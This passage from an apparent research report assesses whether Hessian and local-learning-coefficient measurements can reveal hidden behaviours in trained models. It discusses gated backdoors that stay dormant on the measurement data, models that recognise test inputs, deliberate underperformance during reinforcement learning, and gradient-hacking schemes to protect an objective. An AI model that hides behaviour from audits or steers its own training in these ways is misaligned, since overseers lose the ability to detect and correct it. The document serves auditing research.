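If the **localisation strength** $\gamma$ is too small, the chain can move to a minimum with lower loss, and the estimate can become negative. If $\gamma$ is too large, the pull towards $w^*$ overwhelms the gradient, and the samples no longer reflect the shape of the loss.

Lau and colleagues consider step size the most important setting. The estimate is too low if the steps are too small for the chain to spread out fully, while steps that are too large cause numerical errors that inflate the estimate or make the run diverge. They recommend checking that the average acceptance probability, a standard measure of sampling error, is between 0.90 and 0.95.

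The sampling chain starts at a minimum, so the recorded loss is low at first. The chain has to run until the loss stops rising, because even a slow rise can mean that the estimate is substantially too low.

Settings that suit a final checkpoint can fail on an earlier one, so Hoogland and colleagues also tested theirs on some earlier checkpoints. They reset the random seed before each estimate so that every checkpoint received the same batches and noise. The LLC is defined only at a minimum, and a mid-training checkpoint usually isn't one, so the theory doesn't fully justify estimates made during training. Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates throughout training if $\gamma$ is large enough, but a large $\gamma$ also makes the estimate start to depend on curvature.

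### How rescaling can change an estimate

Consider a direction in which the loss has curvature $h$. The localisation term adds to the effective curvature, so even a perfect sampler returns

$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h + \gamma}$$

instead of 1/2. Take $n\beta = 21.7$ and $\gamma = 100$, which are close to the settings Hoogland and colleagues used for a small language model. At $(1, 1)$, where $h = 2$, the estimate is 0.15. At $(10, 0.1)$, where $h = 100.01$, it is 0.48. The true value is 0.5 at both.

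The step size adds a second error. With $s = 0.001$ and 200 steps, again close to the language-model settings, the expected estimate is still about 0.15 at the first point but rises to about 1.1 at the second, because the steps are too large for the steeper valley there. At $(100, 0.01)$ the run diverges. An auditor would notice the divergence but might accept an estimate of 1.1.

When $\gamma$ is much larger than $n\beta h$ in every direction, the estimate is approximately

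$$\hat\lambda \approx \frac{n\beta}{2\gamma} \operatorname{tr}(H)$$

A heavily localised LLC estimate is a multiple of the Hessian trace, so rescaling can inflate both.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator by rescaling two adjacent layers of a small rectified network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed the same up to statistical error. They used a preconditioner, which gives different weights different step sizes, and set it by hand using the same factor $\alpha$ that they had used to rescale the network. An auditor wouldn't know $\alpha$. Lau and colleagues say that a practical version would have to learn the preconditioner during sampling, and they point to standard methods for this, but they did not test one. In a simple rectified network, an auditor could also undo the rescaling without knowing about it, by rebalancing the layers before sampling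 so that each unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms.

A person who can edit the weights can therefore influence a badly tuned estimate, but not the LLC itself. The person who runs the sampler can change the estimate more easily, by choosing $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $s$. A developer should fix these settings before seeing any results, as with the perturbation size in sharpness measures.

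### Checks against known values

Mathematicians have derived exact learning coefficients for very few kinds of network. The most useful of these is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix after another, with no nonlinear steps in between. The two-weight network is the smallest example. Deep linear networks can only compute linear functions, but their loss landscapes are complicated. A 2024 formula by Miki Aoyagi gives their learning coefficients.

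Lau and colleagues generated more than 500 random deep linear networks with between about a thousand and 100 million weights, and compared the estimated LLCs with the values given by the formula. The two agreed closely across the whole range of sizes, whether the sampler started at the weights that had generated the data or at weights found by training. The formula gives the smallest LLC among all the best solutions, while the estimator measures the LLC at one of them, but the agreement suggests the difference is small.

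Nonlinear networks have no comparable check. On a rectified network with two hidden layers of 20 units, Furman and Lau found that SGLD gives nearly the same answer as a slower method that uses the whole dataset at every step. This is evidence that random batches add little error, but both methods use the same formula and could share its errors. Furman and Lau say that verifying the estimator on nonlinear networks will require substantial new mathematics. Lau and colleagues also conjecture but do not prove that replacing the small ball in the definition with the localisation term yields the same $\lambda$.

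The successful checks also used much more careful sampling than most applications do. For the largest linear networks, Lau and colleagues took 50,000 steps, kept only the last tenth, and set $\gamma = 1$. For a language model with 3.4 million weights, they took 200 steps with $\gamma = 100$. The language-model estimates were very consistent across ten training runs, but this does not establish that they were accurate, because a sampler that is too strongly localised would also give consistent estimates.

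Computing time also limits LLC estimation. Hoogland and colleagues spent about 200 hours on an A100 processor estimating the LLC at every checkpoint of a two-layer model with about 3 million weights. With fewer chains, the estimates for each additional training run took about 2 hours on a different type of processor.

The estimates suggest that trained networks use few of their degrees of freedom. An image classifier with 1.86 million weights had an estimated LLC of about 1,000. If its loss were quadratic in every weight, the LLC would be about 932,000.

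Estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) also depend on training settings. Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-18 with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum (the share of each update carried over to the next). Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the LLC and raised accuracy on new images, even though the training loss fell to zero in most runs. As with sharpness, whoever chooses the training settings can change the LLC without editing any weights. But since accuracy on new images changed too, the networks had learned different functions, and their LLCs should have differed.

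### Stages in the training of small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues used LLC curves to divide training into stages. They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve, and placed a boundary wherever it briefly levelled off. They then looked for changes in the model's behavior and internal workings. The table gives the stages for the two-layer language model.

| Training steps | What changed |
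|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common phrases of three or four tokens and began to use word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads began to attend to the previous token; the LLC fell |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and predictions improved with more context |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

An attention head is a component that copies information from one position in the text to another. Induction heads continue repeated patterns. When a token appears for the second time, they find its first appearance and raise the probability of the token that followed it. Induction heads work together with the heads that formed in the previous stage.

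The second model, which had about 50,000 weights, had to work out a linear rule from examples in its input and apply it to a new case. By step 1,000 it had learned the best prediction that ignores the examples, and by step 40,000 it had learned to use them. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000 the LLC fell substantially, while the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Many weights in its normalisation layers also went to zero during this period, which made the output insensitive to many other weights. Hoogland and colleagues think this explains part of the fall in the LLC.

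A falling LLC isn't necessarily a good sign. In this case, the model became simpler by this measure while becoming less reliable on inputs unlike its training data, where a developer would want reassurance. The curvature statistics that Hoogland and colleagues tried on this model did not show the same clear stage boundaries.

The evidence that the stages are real is decent but not conclusive. Other random seeds gave similar divisions, and the researchers matched most stages to an identifiable change in the model. But they searched for those changes after drawing the boundaries, and found none for the last stage of either model. They do not claim that changes in the LLC cause changes in structure, or the reverse. They also expect only large changes to produce separate plateaus. The attention heads that later formed the induction mechanism began to connect during the second stage, before the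 outputs or attention patterns showed it, and no stage boundary marked this change. A small hidden behaviour could be equally hard to find in an LLC curve for the whole model.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, performs badly on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly improves on them. This is a useful test because the training loss barely changes during the improvement. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network to add numbers modulo 53 on 40% of the possible sums. The network had 1,024 hidden units, each of which squares its input.

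Averaged over 100 random seeds, the LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen sums increased sharply, while accuracy on the training sums hardly changed. Cullen and colleagues computed the LLC from training data alone, so the estimates contained information about generalisation that the training accuracy did not. The Hessian trace followed almost the same path until the end of the transition, after which the LLC kept falling to a plateau but the trace began to rise. The researchers suggest that the network was still becoming less complex while its loss became steeper in the directions it used.

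Singular learning theory offers a reason to expect a move towards lower LLC. In Bayesian learning, the probability that the data assign to a region of weights depends on its free energy:

$$F \approx n L_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n$$

Lower free energy means higher probability. If two solutions fit 1,000 training examples equally well but one has an LLC 10 lower than the other, the region around the lower-LLC solution is roughly $1000^{10} = 10^{30}$ times more probable. But ordinary training is not Bayesian sampling, and Cullen and colleagues say the formula describes which solution is statistically favoured, not when or whether training will reach it.

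Cullen and colleagues' formulas for this network do not predict that the LLC falls during grokking. For a network that has memorised the training sums using nearly random hidden units, the formula gives an LLC of at most $\tfrac{1}{2}pK$, or 27,136, where $p = 53$ and $K = 1{,}024$ is the number of hidden units. For a typical solution that generalises, the formula gives a higher value, $\tfrac{1}{2}K(3p-1)$, or 80,896. The two values aren't strictly comparable, because the first formula treats the hidden units as frozen and counts only the output weights. Cullen and colleagues also describe the second as a reference value that a trained network may fall below. The evidence that the LLC falls is therefore the measured curve, and the fall is not yet fully explained.

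The second formula illustrates what the LLC leaves out. Half of the network's 162,816 weights is 81,408, and the formula gives exactly 512 less. That difference is 1/2 for each of the 1,024 hidden units, because each unit has one direction in which its weights can be rescaled without changing the output, and that direction adds nothing to the LLC.

The formula also predicts that the LLC grows in proportion to the number of hidden units, and the experimental results matched this, although networks of every width learned the task. A high LLC may therefore mean only that the network is large. Cullen and colleagues treat absolute LLC values as dependent on the sampler and compare only estimates made with identical settings.

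None of the models in these four papers had a planted backdoor or a hidden goal. A direct test would need pairs of models with the same architecture and nearly the same training loss, where one model in each pair has a known hidden goal. The sampler settings would also need to be fixed in advance. Even if the LLC distinguished the two models in each pair, we could not predict from the theory which one should have the higher value.

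## How the choice of data limits loss-landscape measurements

Like a probe's score, the Hessian and the LLC depend on the inputs the researcher chooses, in this case the dataset $D$ used to compute the loss. A test of whether the LLC responds to a hidden goal would therefore also depend on $D$. If the model behaves differently on inputs outside $D$, the weights responsible may have no effect on the measured loss.

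### A model with a gate

A very small model shows the problem. It receives a number $x$ and outputs

$$f(x) = a\,x + g(x)\,b\,x$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are weights, and $g(x)$ is a gate that equals 0 on ordinary inputs and 1 on inputs that contain a trigger. The model outputs $ax$ on ordinary inputs and $(a+b)x$ on triggered ones, so $b$ is a backdoor. With the squared loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[(f(x) - y)^2]$, where $y$ is the correct output and the average runs over $D$, the Hessian is

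$$H = \begin{pmatrix} \mathbb{E}[x^2] & \mathbb{E}[g\,x^2] \\ \mathbb{E}[g\,x^2] & \mathbb{E}[g^2x^2] \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom-right entry, the curvature along $b$, is zero if $D$ contains no triggered input. In that case $b$ never enters the calculation, so the measurement gives the same result whether $b$ is 0 or 1,000. If $x^2 = 1$, the curvature is 0.01 when 1% of the inputs contain the trigger and 1 when all of them do.

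The LLC estimate depends on this curvature too, through the same formula that showed how localisation affects rescaled weights. To derive it, take a direction with curvature $h$, and let $\delta$ be the distance the sampler has moved along it. The loss rises by $\tfrac{1}{2}h\delta^2$, so the sampler draws $\delta$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(n\beta h + \gamma)\,\delta^2\Big)$$

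This is a bell curve with variance $1/(n\beta h + \gamma)$. The average rise in loss is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2}h/(n\beta h + \gamma)$. The estimator multiplies this by $n\beta$, so the direction adds

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h + \gamma}$$

With $n\beta = 1000$ and $\gamma = 100$, moving $b$ alone adds 0 when $h = 0$, about 0.045 when $h = 0.01$ and about 0.45 when $h = 1$.

If the sampler moves $a$ and $b$ together, the estimate is the sum of this formula over the Hessian's two eigenvalues. The table is for a model that fits every input in $D$ perfectly.

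| Share of triggered inputs in $D$ | Curvature along $b$ | True LLC | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.48 |

The true LLC jumps from 0.5 to 1 as soon as $D$ contains any triggered inputs, because its definition uses arbitrarily small loss tolerances, at which even a tiny curvature matters. The estimate, however, hardly changes when 1% of the inputs are triggered. The true LLC falls back to 0.5 when every input contains the trigger, because the loss then depends only on $a + b$, and the sampler can raise $a$ and lower $b$ by the same amount without changing the loss. An auditor who measured ordinary and triggered inputs separately would therefore get nearly the same number both times, and could find out that the model uses two weights rather than one only by measuring a mixture.

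The estimate also depends on the answers in the dataset. Suppose that 1% of the inputs contain the trigger, but the auditor doesn't know about the backdoor and pairs them with the ordinary answer, $ax$. If $b = 1$, the model gets these inputs wrong, and the sampler can lower the loss by shrinking $b$. If the sampler moves only $b$, the estimate is about $-0.82$. A negative value would alert the auditor, but so would the model's wrong answers, which are much easier to find.

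### Rare behaviours

A direction adds half of its maximum when $h = \gamma/n\beta$, which is 0.1 at these settings. In the gated model, $h$ is the share of triggered inputs, so a behaviour that appears on fewer than one input in ten adds less than half of its maximum. A behaviour that appears on one input in 10,000 adds 0.0005. Raising $\beta$ so that $n\beta = 100{,}000$ would increase the 1% backdoor's contribution from 0.045 to 0.45, although the sampler would need much smaller steps. When $h$ is exactly zero, the direction adds nothing at any setting.

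Chen and Murfet (2025) prove a related result for language models in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. They break the distribution of text into patterns and rank them by size. In the simplest kind of pattern, one token always follows another and never follows anything else, and the pattern's size is the square root of the pair's probability. Under certain assumptions, removing the small patterns from the data can change an LLC estimate only by a limited amount. The estimate therefore reflects a simplified version of the data, and $\beta$ controls how much detail that version keeps.

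One of the theorem's demanding assumptions is that $n\beta M < \gamma$, where $M$ can be any upper limit on the curvature around the trained weights. By the formula above, every direction then adds less than half of its full value. Chen and Murfet used $n\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 300$ in recent experiments on Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, which requires $M < 30$. They found no curvature measurements for large transformers, but the largest curvature of a small image classifier in earlier work was about 150. The theorem may therefore not apply to their own settings, although the formula still suggests very low sensitivity there. A direction with a curvature of 1 adds 0.016, and one with a curvature of 0.01 adds 0.00017.

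The theorem also assumes that the small patterns barely affect the model's average loss and gradients. Chen and Murfet motivate the condition on gradients with patterns the model has no capacity to learn. A hidden behaviour is something the model has learned, so the assumption is safe only if the behaviour is very rare in the data.

Small contributions can add up. A behaviour spread over 1,000 directions, each with a curvature of 0.01, would add 45 to the LLC at the first settings. An auditor would notice this increase only if they knew what the LLC would have been without the behaviour.

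A sampling run can also miss a rare behaviour. A chain of 200 steps with 100 inputs per batch uses 20,000 inputs. If one input in 100,000 contains the trigger for the behaviour, there is an 82% chance that none of those 20,000 contain it.

### Dormant mechanisms

If the measurement data never trigger a backdoor, the term $g(x)\,b\,x$ is zero on every input. The measurement then misses the backdoor because of the choice of data rather than manipulation, and a probe run on the same inputs misses it for the same reason.

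When the data include a trigger, the probe has an advantage because it scores each input separately. If one input in 100 contains the trigger, the other 99 don't dilute its score, whereas the curvature is averaged over all 100. A developer can also keep running the probe after deployment, when a user may enter the trigger for the first time. A loss-landscape measurement made before deployment does not cover that input.

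A weight statistic can find a dormant backdoor because it doesn't depend on $D$. Khilar's statistic, with a threshold set on clean models, flagged every backdoor in the paper, including some whose triggers it could not identify.

The dormant weights can also help a different kind of detector. When the sampler runs on ordinary inputs, only the pull towards the starting point restrains $b$, so at the settings above, the loss on a triggered input would rise on average twelve times as much as the loss on an ordinary one. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) detects anomalies by comparing how the losses on trusted and test inputs vary together during sampling.

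### Models that recognise the measurement data

Now suppose the gate responds to whether an input looks like a test, so that $g$ is 0 on test-like inputs and 1 on inputs that look like real use. If everything in $D$ looks like a test, the curvature along $b$ is zero, as it was for the dormant backdoor. A larger and more varied test set might eventually contain the backdoor's trigger phrase, but the curvature here stays zero if the model also classifies the new inputs as tests.

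Recognition can mislead a probe even when the model still gives the deceptive answer, as in the earlier two-unit example. Shifting the activation does not hide the behaviour from a loss-landscape measurement, because the deceptive answer is part of the output and the weights that produce it still affect the loss. A model with this kind of gate avoids leaving a trace in the curvature by behaving like an ordinary model on $D$. This gives loss-landscape measurements an advantage over probes, but a limited one, because a single number such as the LLC doesn't identify which behaviour contributed to it.

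The auditor benefits when the model mistakes test inputs for real use. If it does so on 10% of them, the gate opens on those inputs and the estimated LLC rises from 0.45 to 0.69. The scores in *EvalDetectBench* suggest that current models make such mistakes fairly often, at least when asked to classify transcripts. A gate that opens slightly on every input is harder to notice, because the formula squares $g$. If $g = 0.1$ on all inputs, the curvature along $b$ is only 0.01.

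The sampler might also disrupt the recognition. A probe uses the model as trained, so the gate has to work at only one setting of the weights. LLC estimation computes the loss at many altered settings, which also change the weights that compute $g$. Suppose the gate opens when a weighted sum of 4,096 activations, each about 1 in size, crosses a threshold. With $\gamma = 100$, the sampler eventually spreads each weight by about $1/\sqrt{\gamma} = 0.1$ in directions that don't affect the loss. The weighted sum then varies by about $\sqrt{4096} \times 0.1 = 6.4$. If test inputs normally fall 3 below the threshold, the gate would open on them at about a third of the altered settings, and the hidden behaviour would appear on the measurement data.

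This protection may be weaker than it sounds, because the sampler favours weights with low loss. If opening the gate raises the loss by $\Delta$, the sampler multiplies the relative probability of those settings by $e^{-n\beta\Delta}$. In this example, the gate adds at most about 0.15 to the estimate, when $n\beta\Delta$ is close to 1, and only 0.0002 when $n\beta\Delta$ is 10. So the sampler may rarely sample the settings where recognition breaks down. Plain random noise on the weights, similar to the noise in Cheng and colleagues' perturbation measure, does not favour low-loss weights. With noise of 0.1 per weight and $b = 1$, the average loss would rise by about 0.16.

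The Hessian has no protection of this kind because it describes infinitesimal changes to the weights, which don't break a gate with any safety margin. The exact LLC has none either, because its tolerances are arbitrarily small. Any protection comes from the size of the perturbations. A larger $\gamma$ makes them smaller, so settings that stabilise the estimate also help to keep the model's recognition intact.

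This argument rests on an invented gate rather than an experiment. In a trained model, ordinary tasks might also use the gate's weights and keep the sampler from moving them far, or several copies of the gate might make recognition more robust. Researchers could test the argument by planting a test-recogniser in a model and recording how often it still works as the sampler moves the weights.

### Measuring one dataset or component at a time

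If a measurement depends on the data, a researcher can vary the data deliberately. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) defines an LLC for any dataset and any component of a model, such as one attention head. The sampler changes only that component's weights and keeps the others at their trained values. It computes both gradients and losses on the chosen dataset, which need not resemble the training data.

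Wang and colleagues estimated LLCs for attention heads in the two-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into training stages. The model has 16 attention heads, two of which are induction heads. At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly identical LLC estimates on the Pile, the large text collection used for training, but one had a clearly higher estimate on computer code from GitHub. Wang and colleagues predicted from this that the higher-scoring head had specialised in patterns common in code. To check, they replaced each head's output with its average and looked at which predictions worsened most. The predictions most affected by replacing the higher-scoring head's output involved more punctuation and special characters. The estimates on code also showed that the two heads had formed several thousand training steps apart.

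This is good evidence that a second dataset can reveal a difference that the first does not. However, the researchers already suspected that code would matter because it contains so many repeated patterns. Nobody had planted a behaviour in this model, and an auditor looking for an unknown planted behaviour has less idea which dataset to try.

Restricting the measurement to one component can also stop the sampler from disrupting the network's recognition of a test, because the weights that recognise the test may be among those held fixed.

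Wang and colleagues also took Hessian measurements on chosen datasets. On GitHub code, the Hessian trace was noisy and did not clearly follow the stages of training, although they suspect a problem with their method. They computed each trace from 100 samples. If 1% of the available samples contained a trigger, a random set of 100 would have a 37% chance of containing no triggers.

The rank of the Hessian, the number of its nonzero eigenvalues, looks more promising in theory, because half the rank is a lower bound on the LLC. In the gated model, the rank is 1 on ordinary inputs and 2 on any mixture. But estimating the rank requires a cutoff below which eigenvalues count as zero. In one version, Wang and colleagues set it at 7% of the largest eigenvalue, which is too high to count the 1% backdoor's eigenvalue, at about 1% of the largest. Their rank estimates for the language model were inconclusive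 as well.

They also estimated the trace of the Fisher information matrix, using text the model had generated. This avoids the need for correct answers, but it gives the model some control over the data used to measure it. If a backdoored model never wrote its own trigger, the backdoor would stay dormant throughout the measurement.

### Comparing several datasets

An auditor could measure one checkpoint on test prompts and on records of real use, with the same sampler settings, and look for a difference, though some difference is normal. For the whole two-layer model, Wang and colleagues found higher LLCs on mathematics abstracts than on computer science abstracts, followed by physics and economics. On most datasets, including short stories and several human languages, the LLC curve over training looked like the original curve shifted up or down. Programming languages were the exception.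 Some stage boundaries also moved slightly, which the researchers attribute mainly to a change in $n\beta$ from 23 to 30.

The gap between estimates on two datasets is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. In the gated model, switching from ordinary inputs to a mixture with 10% triggered inputs raises the estimate by 0.24. In a comparison model without the gated part, $f(x) = ax$, the estimate would not change. For a real model, the auditor could use the gap in a trusted model or an earlier checkpoint as the baseline. As with sharpness, a change in the gap might only reflect an ordinary new skill.

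Records of real use are especially valuable because the gate depends only on the input. If the auditor replays a complete input exactly, including any system instructions and earlier conversation, $g(x)$ takes the same value it took in deployment. Leaving out part of the original context could change how the model classifies the input. The model's recorded replies can serve as the target text. Replaying records also works for probes, but it does not help with a trigger that no user has entered yet.

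Running the sampler again for each dataset takes a lot of compute, so some researchers estimate how a small change in the data would affect a component, a response they call a susceptibility. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shifted the data of a language model with 3 million weights towards sources such as GitHub code or legal text. The pattern of susceptibilities separated the induction heads from the heads that predict common phrases.

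Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give the formula for a single token $y$ in context $x$:

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\; \ell_{xy} - L\big]$$

Here $\phi_C$ is the change in average loss when only component $C$ moves, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token, and the covariance is taken over the sampled weights. Researchers can estimate this covariance for many candidate inputs from weights sampled using the original data, without a new sampling run for each input.

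This shortcut fails on the dormant backdoor. If the original data contain no trigger, moving $b$ never changes the average loss, so $\phi_b$ is always zero. The covariance is then zero even when the candidate input contains the trigger. To detect $b$ with an LLC estimate, the auditor has to put triggered inputs into the data the sampler runs on.

Wang and Murfet use susceptibilities to choose training data, but someone who wanted a checkpoint to pass an audit could also use them to choose measurement data. They could look for a plausible dataset that keeps the LLC in the expected range, without changing any weights. An auditor can prevent this by choosing the measurement data independently and keeping at least some of it secret from the people who trained the model.

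## Whether a model can steer its own gradients and curvature

A model can keep a behaviour out of a curvature reading by recognising the measurement data. If it could influence its own training, it might also be able to steer its weights towards values where the Hessian or the LLC looks unremarkable. How much influence it has depends on where the training data come from.

### Supervised training on fixed data

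In supervised training, the developer supplies each input $x$ and its correct answer $y$. If $f(x; w)$ is the model's output, the chain rule gives the gradient as

$$\nabla_w L = J^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}, \qquad J = \frac{\partial f}{\partial w}$$

The matrix $J$ lists how fast each output changes with each weight, and $\partial L/\partial f$ is the error, which in a language model is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. A model can therefore affect its update only through its outputs and their derivatives at the current weights. If it represents a plan internally, the plan affects the update only by changing the outputs or those derivatives.

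The ordinary loss has no term for a curvature or LLC reading, although developers can add one on purpose. A reading $S(w)$ still moves as a side effect of learning. Over one small step it changes by about

$$\Delta S \approx -\eta\, \nabla S \cdot \nabla L$$

The model could deliberately lower $S$ only if its errors on the developer's data produced a gradient that points along $\nabla S$.

The two-weight network shows how little room this can leave. Its Hessian trace is $u^2 + v^2$, and small training steps leave the imbalance $c = u^2 - v^2$ almost unchanged. Training ends when $uv = y$, so the final trace satisfies

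$$(u^2 + v^2)^2 = c^2 + 4y^2$$

Starting from $(2, 0)$ with a correct answer of 1, the trace ends at $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, whatever errors the network makes on the way. Changing the correct answer to 3 raises the final trace to about 7.2, but the network then outputs 3. This is only an illustration, because real networks have many more minima and the path between them matters. It suggests that control over the data gives more influence over curvature than control over the errors.

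### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model's own actions produce the data. Suppose it chooses between two actions with rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, and let $\theta$ be the difference between their logits, the scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. The first action then has probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$. The expected reward is $pR_1 + (1-p)R_2$, and since $dp/d\theta = p(1-p)$, its gradient is

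$$p(1-p)(R_1 - R_2)$$

The table gives this gradient for a reward gap of 1. The last column gives $1 - p$, the push on $\theta$ from supervised training on a demonstration of the first action.

| Probability of the better action | Reinforcement learning | Supervised demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

If an action starts at a probability of 0.001 and each step moves $\theta$ by the full gradient, reinforcement learning takes about 1,000 steps to raise the probability to 0.5, while training on demonstrations takes about eight. The formula is the same whether the model avoids the action on purpose or has never come across it.

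Experiments on models trained to hide abilities are consistent with this. In *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models*, Krasheninnikov (2024) described models trained to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few supervised examples recovered the hidden ability without the password. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to hold back during reinforcement learning. Some kept the targeted ability hidden until training on supervised examples quickly restored it.

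Behaviour that a model rarely tries also leaves little trace in weight-change statistics. It adds about $\eta\, p(1-p)(R_1 - R_2)\,\nabla_w \theta$ to the weights at each step, so at $p = 0.001$ it contributes almost nothing to the difference between two checkpoints. The statistics are accurate, since training has barely changed the behaviour, but the behaviour could still be present in both checkpoints.

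The quantity $p(1-p)$ is also the Fisher information for $\theta$. So in a Fisher trace computed on text the model generates, a choice with probability 0.001 contributes about 1/250 as much as a 50/50 choice, other things being equal.

None of this lets a model set a reading to a chosen value. Avoiding an action mostly keeps existing weights where they are. A model can also influence which behaviour training reinforces by choosing among equally rewarded actions, much as changing $y$ did in the two-weight network, and the curvature changes as a by-product. To target a particular curvature, the model would still need information about which behaviour produces it.

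### Protecting an objective from gradient descent

*Gradient hacking* (Hubinger, 2019) began the debate about stronger forms of control. In its hypothetical scenario, a developer can run its transparency tools only once, after training. A deceptive model with this information steers its training so that the final model has the same harmful behaviour without the deceptive reasoning that the tools would detect. This is directly relevant to checkpoint measurements, because the model removes the property they measure while keeping the behaviour.

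Hubinger suggested that a model could check whether its objective still meets some criterion and fail badly if it does not. Changing the objective would then raise the loss, so gradient descent would preserve the objective without the model ever needing to fail.

A small example makes the suggestion testable. Let one weight $m$ encode the objective, and suppose the training data favour increasing it, with a slope of 0.1. The check compares $m$ with a stored reference $c$:

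$$L = -0.1\,m + K(m - c)^2$$

where $K = 1000$ sets how badly the model fails. At first $m = c$, so the penalty has zero slope and the first step moves $m$ exactly as it would without the check. *Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* (2022) makes this point in general terms. The post argues that a smooth loss cannot rise at first order in both directions, so a threat of failure further away does not affect the current step. It also reports that Hubinger no longer endorsed the example by November 2022.

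The argument covers only one training step. Over many steps, the check slows the change to the objective but does not stop it. If $c$ were frozen, $m$ would stop after drifting by 0.00005, where the penalty's gradient would cancel the data's. But $c$ is also a weight. Its gradient is $-2K(m - c)$, which is negative once $m$ has moved, so gradient descent raises $c$ too. With sufficiently small steps, the two weights soon rise together at half $m$'s original speed.

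The check would also show up in the Hessian. On inputs where it operates, it creates an eigenvalue of $4K$, or 4,000, and gradient descent with a learning rate above 0.0005 would overshoot. So a model that tried to protect its objective this way would raise the sharpness that an auditor might be measuring. A check that tolerated small deviations would add no curvature at the trained weights, but it would not protect the objective until a deviation exceeded the tolerance. The larger perturbations of an LLC sampler might also trigger it.

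### Attempts to build a gradient hacker

*Obstacles to gradient hacking* (Gao, 2021) summarised a group of researchers' attempt to build a working example by hand. Their design had an honest subnetwork that did the task, a malicious one with a different objective stored in the weights, and an enforcement mechanism that spoiled the honest output unless the malicious subnetwork did well on its own objective. If the design worked, gradient descent would train the malicious subnetwork to reduce the spoiling.

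In this design, gradients have to pass through the enforcement mechanism to reach the malicious subnetwork, but they must not change the mechanism. Otherwise gradient descent switches the mechanism off or makes the stored objective easier until it is trivial. The group considered several kinds of shielding and found none that was both stable and likely to arise in an ordinary architecture. They neither built a working example nor proved that one is impossible.

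A proof in the discussion below Gao's post rules out one idea, that two redundant copies of a circuit could protect each other because changing either one alone makes no difference. Let $C(a, b)$ combine the copies' outputs, and suppose that neither copy receives any gradient when they agree, so both partial derivatives are zero whenever $a = b$. Then

$$\frac{d}{dx}\,C(x, x) = \frac{\partial C}{\partial a} + \frac{\partial C}{\partial b} = 0$$

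so $C(x, x)$ is constant. The copies are safe from gradient descent only if what they agree on has no effect on the output. A participant in the discussion objected that redundancy need not involve a dedicated combining function of this kind, so the proof covers one arrangement and not every form of redundancy.

Gao notes that multiplying a subnetwork's output by zero protects it completely from gradient updates, but also stops it from influencing anything during training, so this is a poor way to steer gradients. In the gated model from the discussion of measurement data, a gate that stays closed throughout training gives the backdoor weight $b$ a gradient of exactly zero. Its survival requires no strategy or information about the training process. The main threat to it is weight decay, which at 0.001% per step would shrink $b$ to 37% of its value after 100,000 steps. Dormancy therefore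 seems a much more likely reason for a hidden behaviour to persist than active control of the gradient.

### Weaker definitions and indirect evidence

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as gradient hacking. EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* (2021) questions the common picture of an agent inside the network that reshapes the loss landscape. It treats the training objective and the model's own objective as two functions of the same weights, with all the training data built in. On that view, the landscape is fixed and the model is a point on it, so Hubinger's "ridge" would have to exist already and training would have to reach it.

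Ngo (2022), in *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples*, uses a weaker definition. The model must use knowledge of how training could proceed to influence training over the medium term, and the training algorithm must not use that knowledge itself. The influence counts even if it later disappears. Ngo now calls this credit hacking, and uses "exploration hacking" for the version in reinforcement learning and "gradient hacking" for the version that exploits gradient descent itself.

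Ngo doubts that a model could create a new local minimum, since such minima are rare in such high-dimensional landscapes. A temporary effect is more plausible. If a model deliberately underperforms to move some of its weights, gradient descent changes those weights and also the weights that produced the decision to underperform. If that decision comes from broad reasoning and world knowledge, the weights behind it may be robust enough for the target weights to move further before the decision disappears. Ngo suggests that the effect might last until deployment, and lists fooling interpretability tools among the concerns.

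A model's influence over its training might be greatest at a saddle point, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others, and a small push can determine where training ends. The two-weight network has a saddle at $(0, 0)$, from which a small push can lead to either $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$. The weights at these two points are very different, but the function is the same and the Hessian trace is 2 at both. A model could therefore influence where training ends without changing the curvature there.

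More recent evidence is indirect. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* (2026) discusses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) meant to bring out a model's full abilities. It draws on work on tamper resistance, in which researchers look for weights that later fine-tuning cannot easily change. One method, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights to withstand them, but several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo the protection. TAR's designers control the data and the optimiser, whereas a model can affect only its activations and outputs. The post argues that if the designers cannot find resistant weights, a model of roughly human ability should find it hard too.

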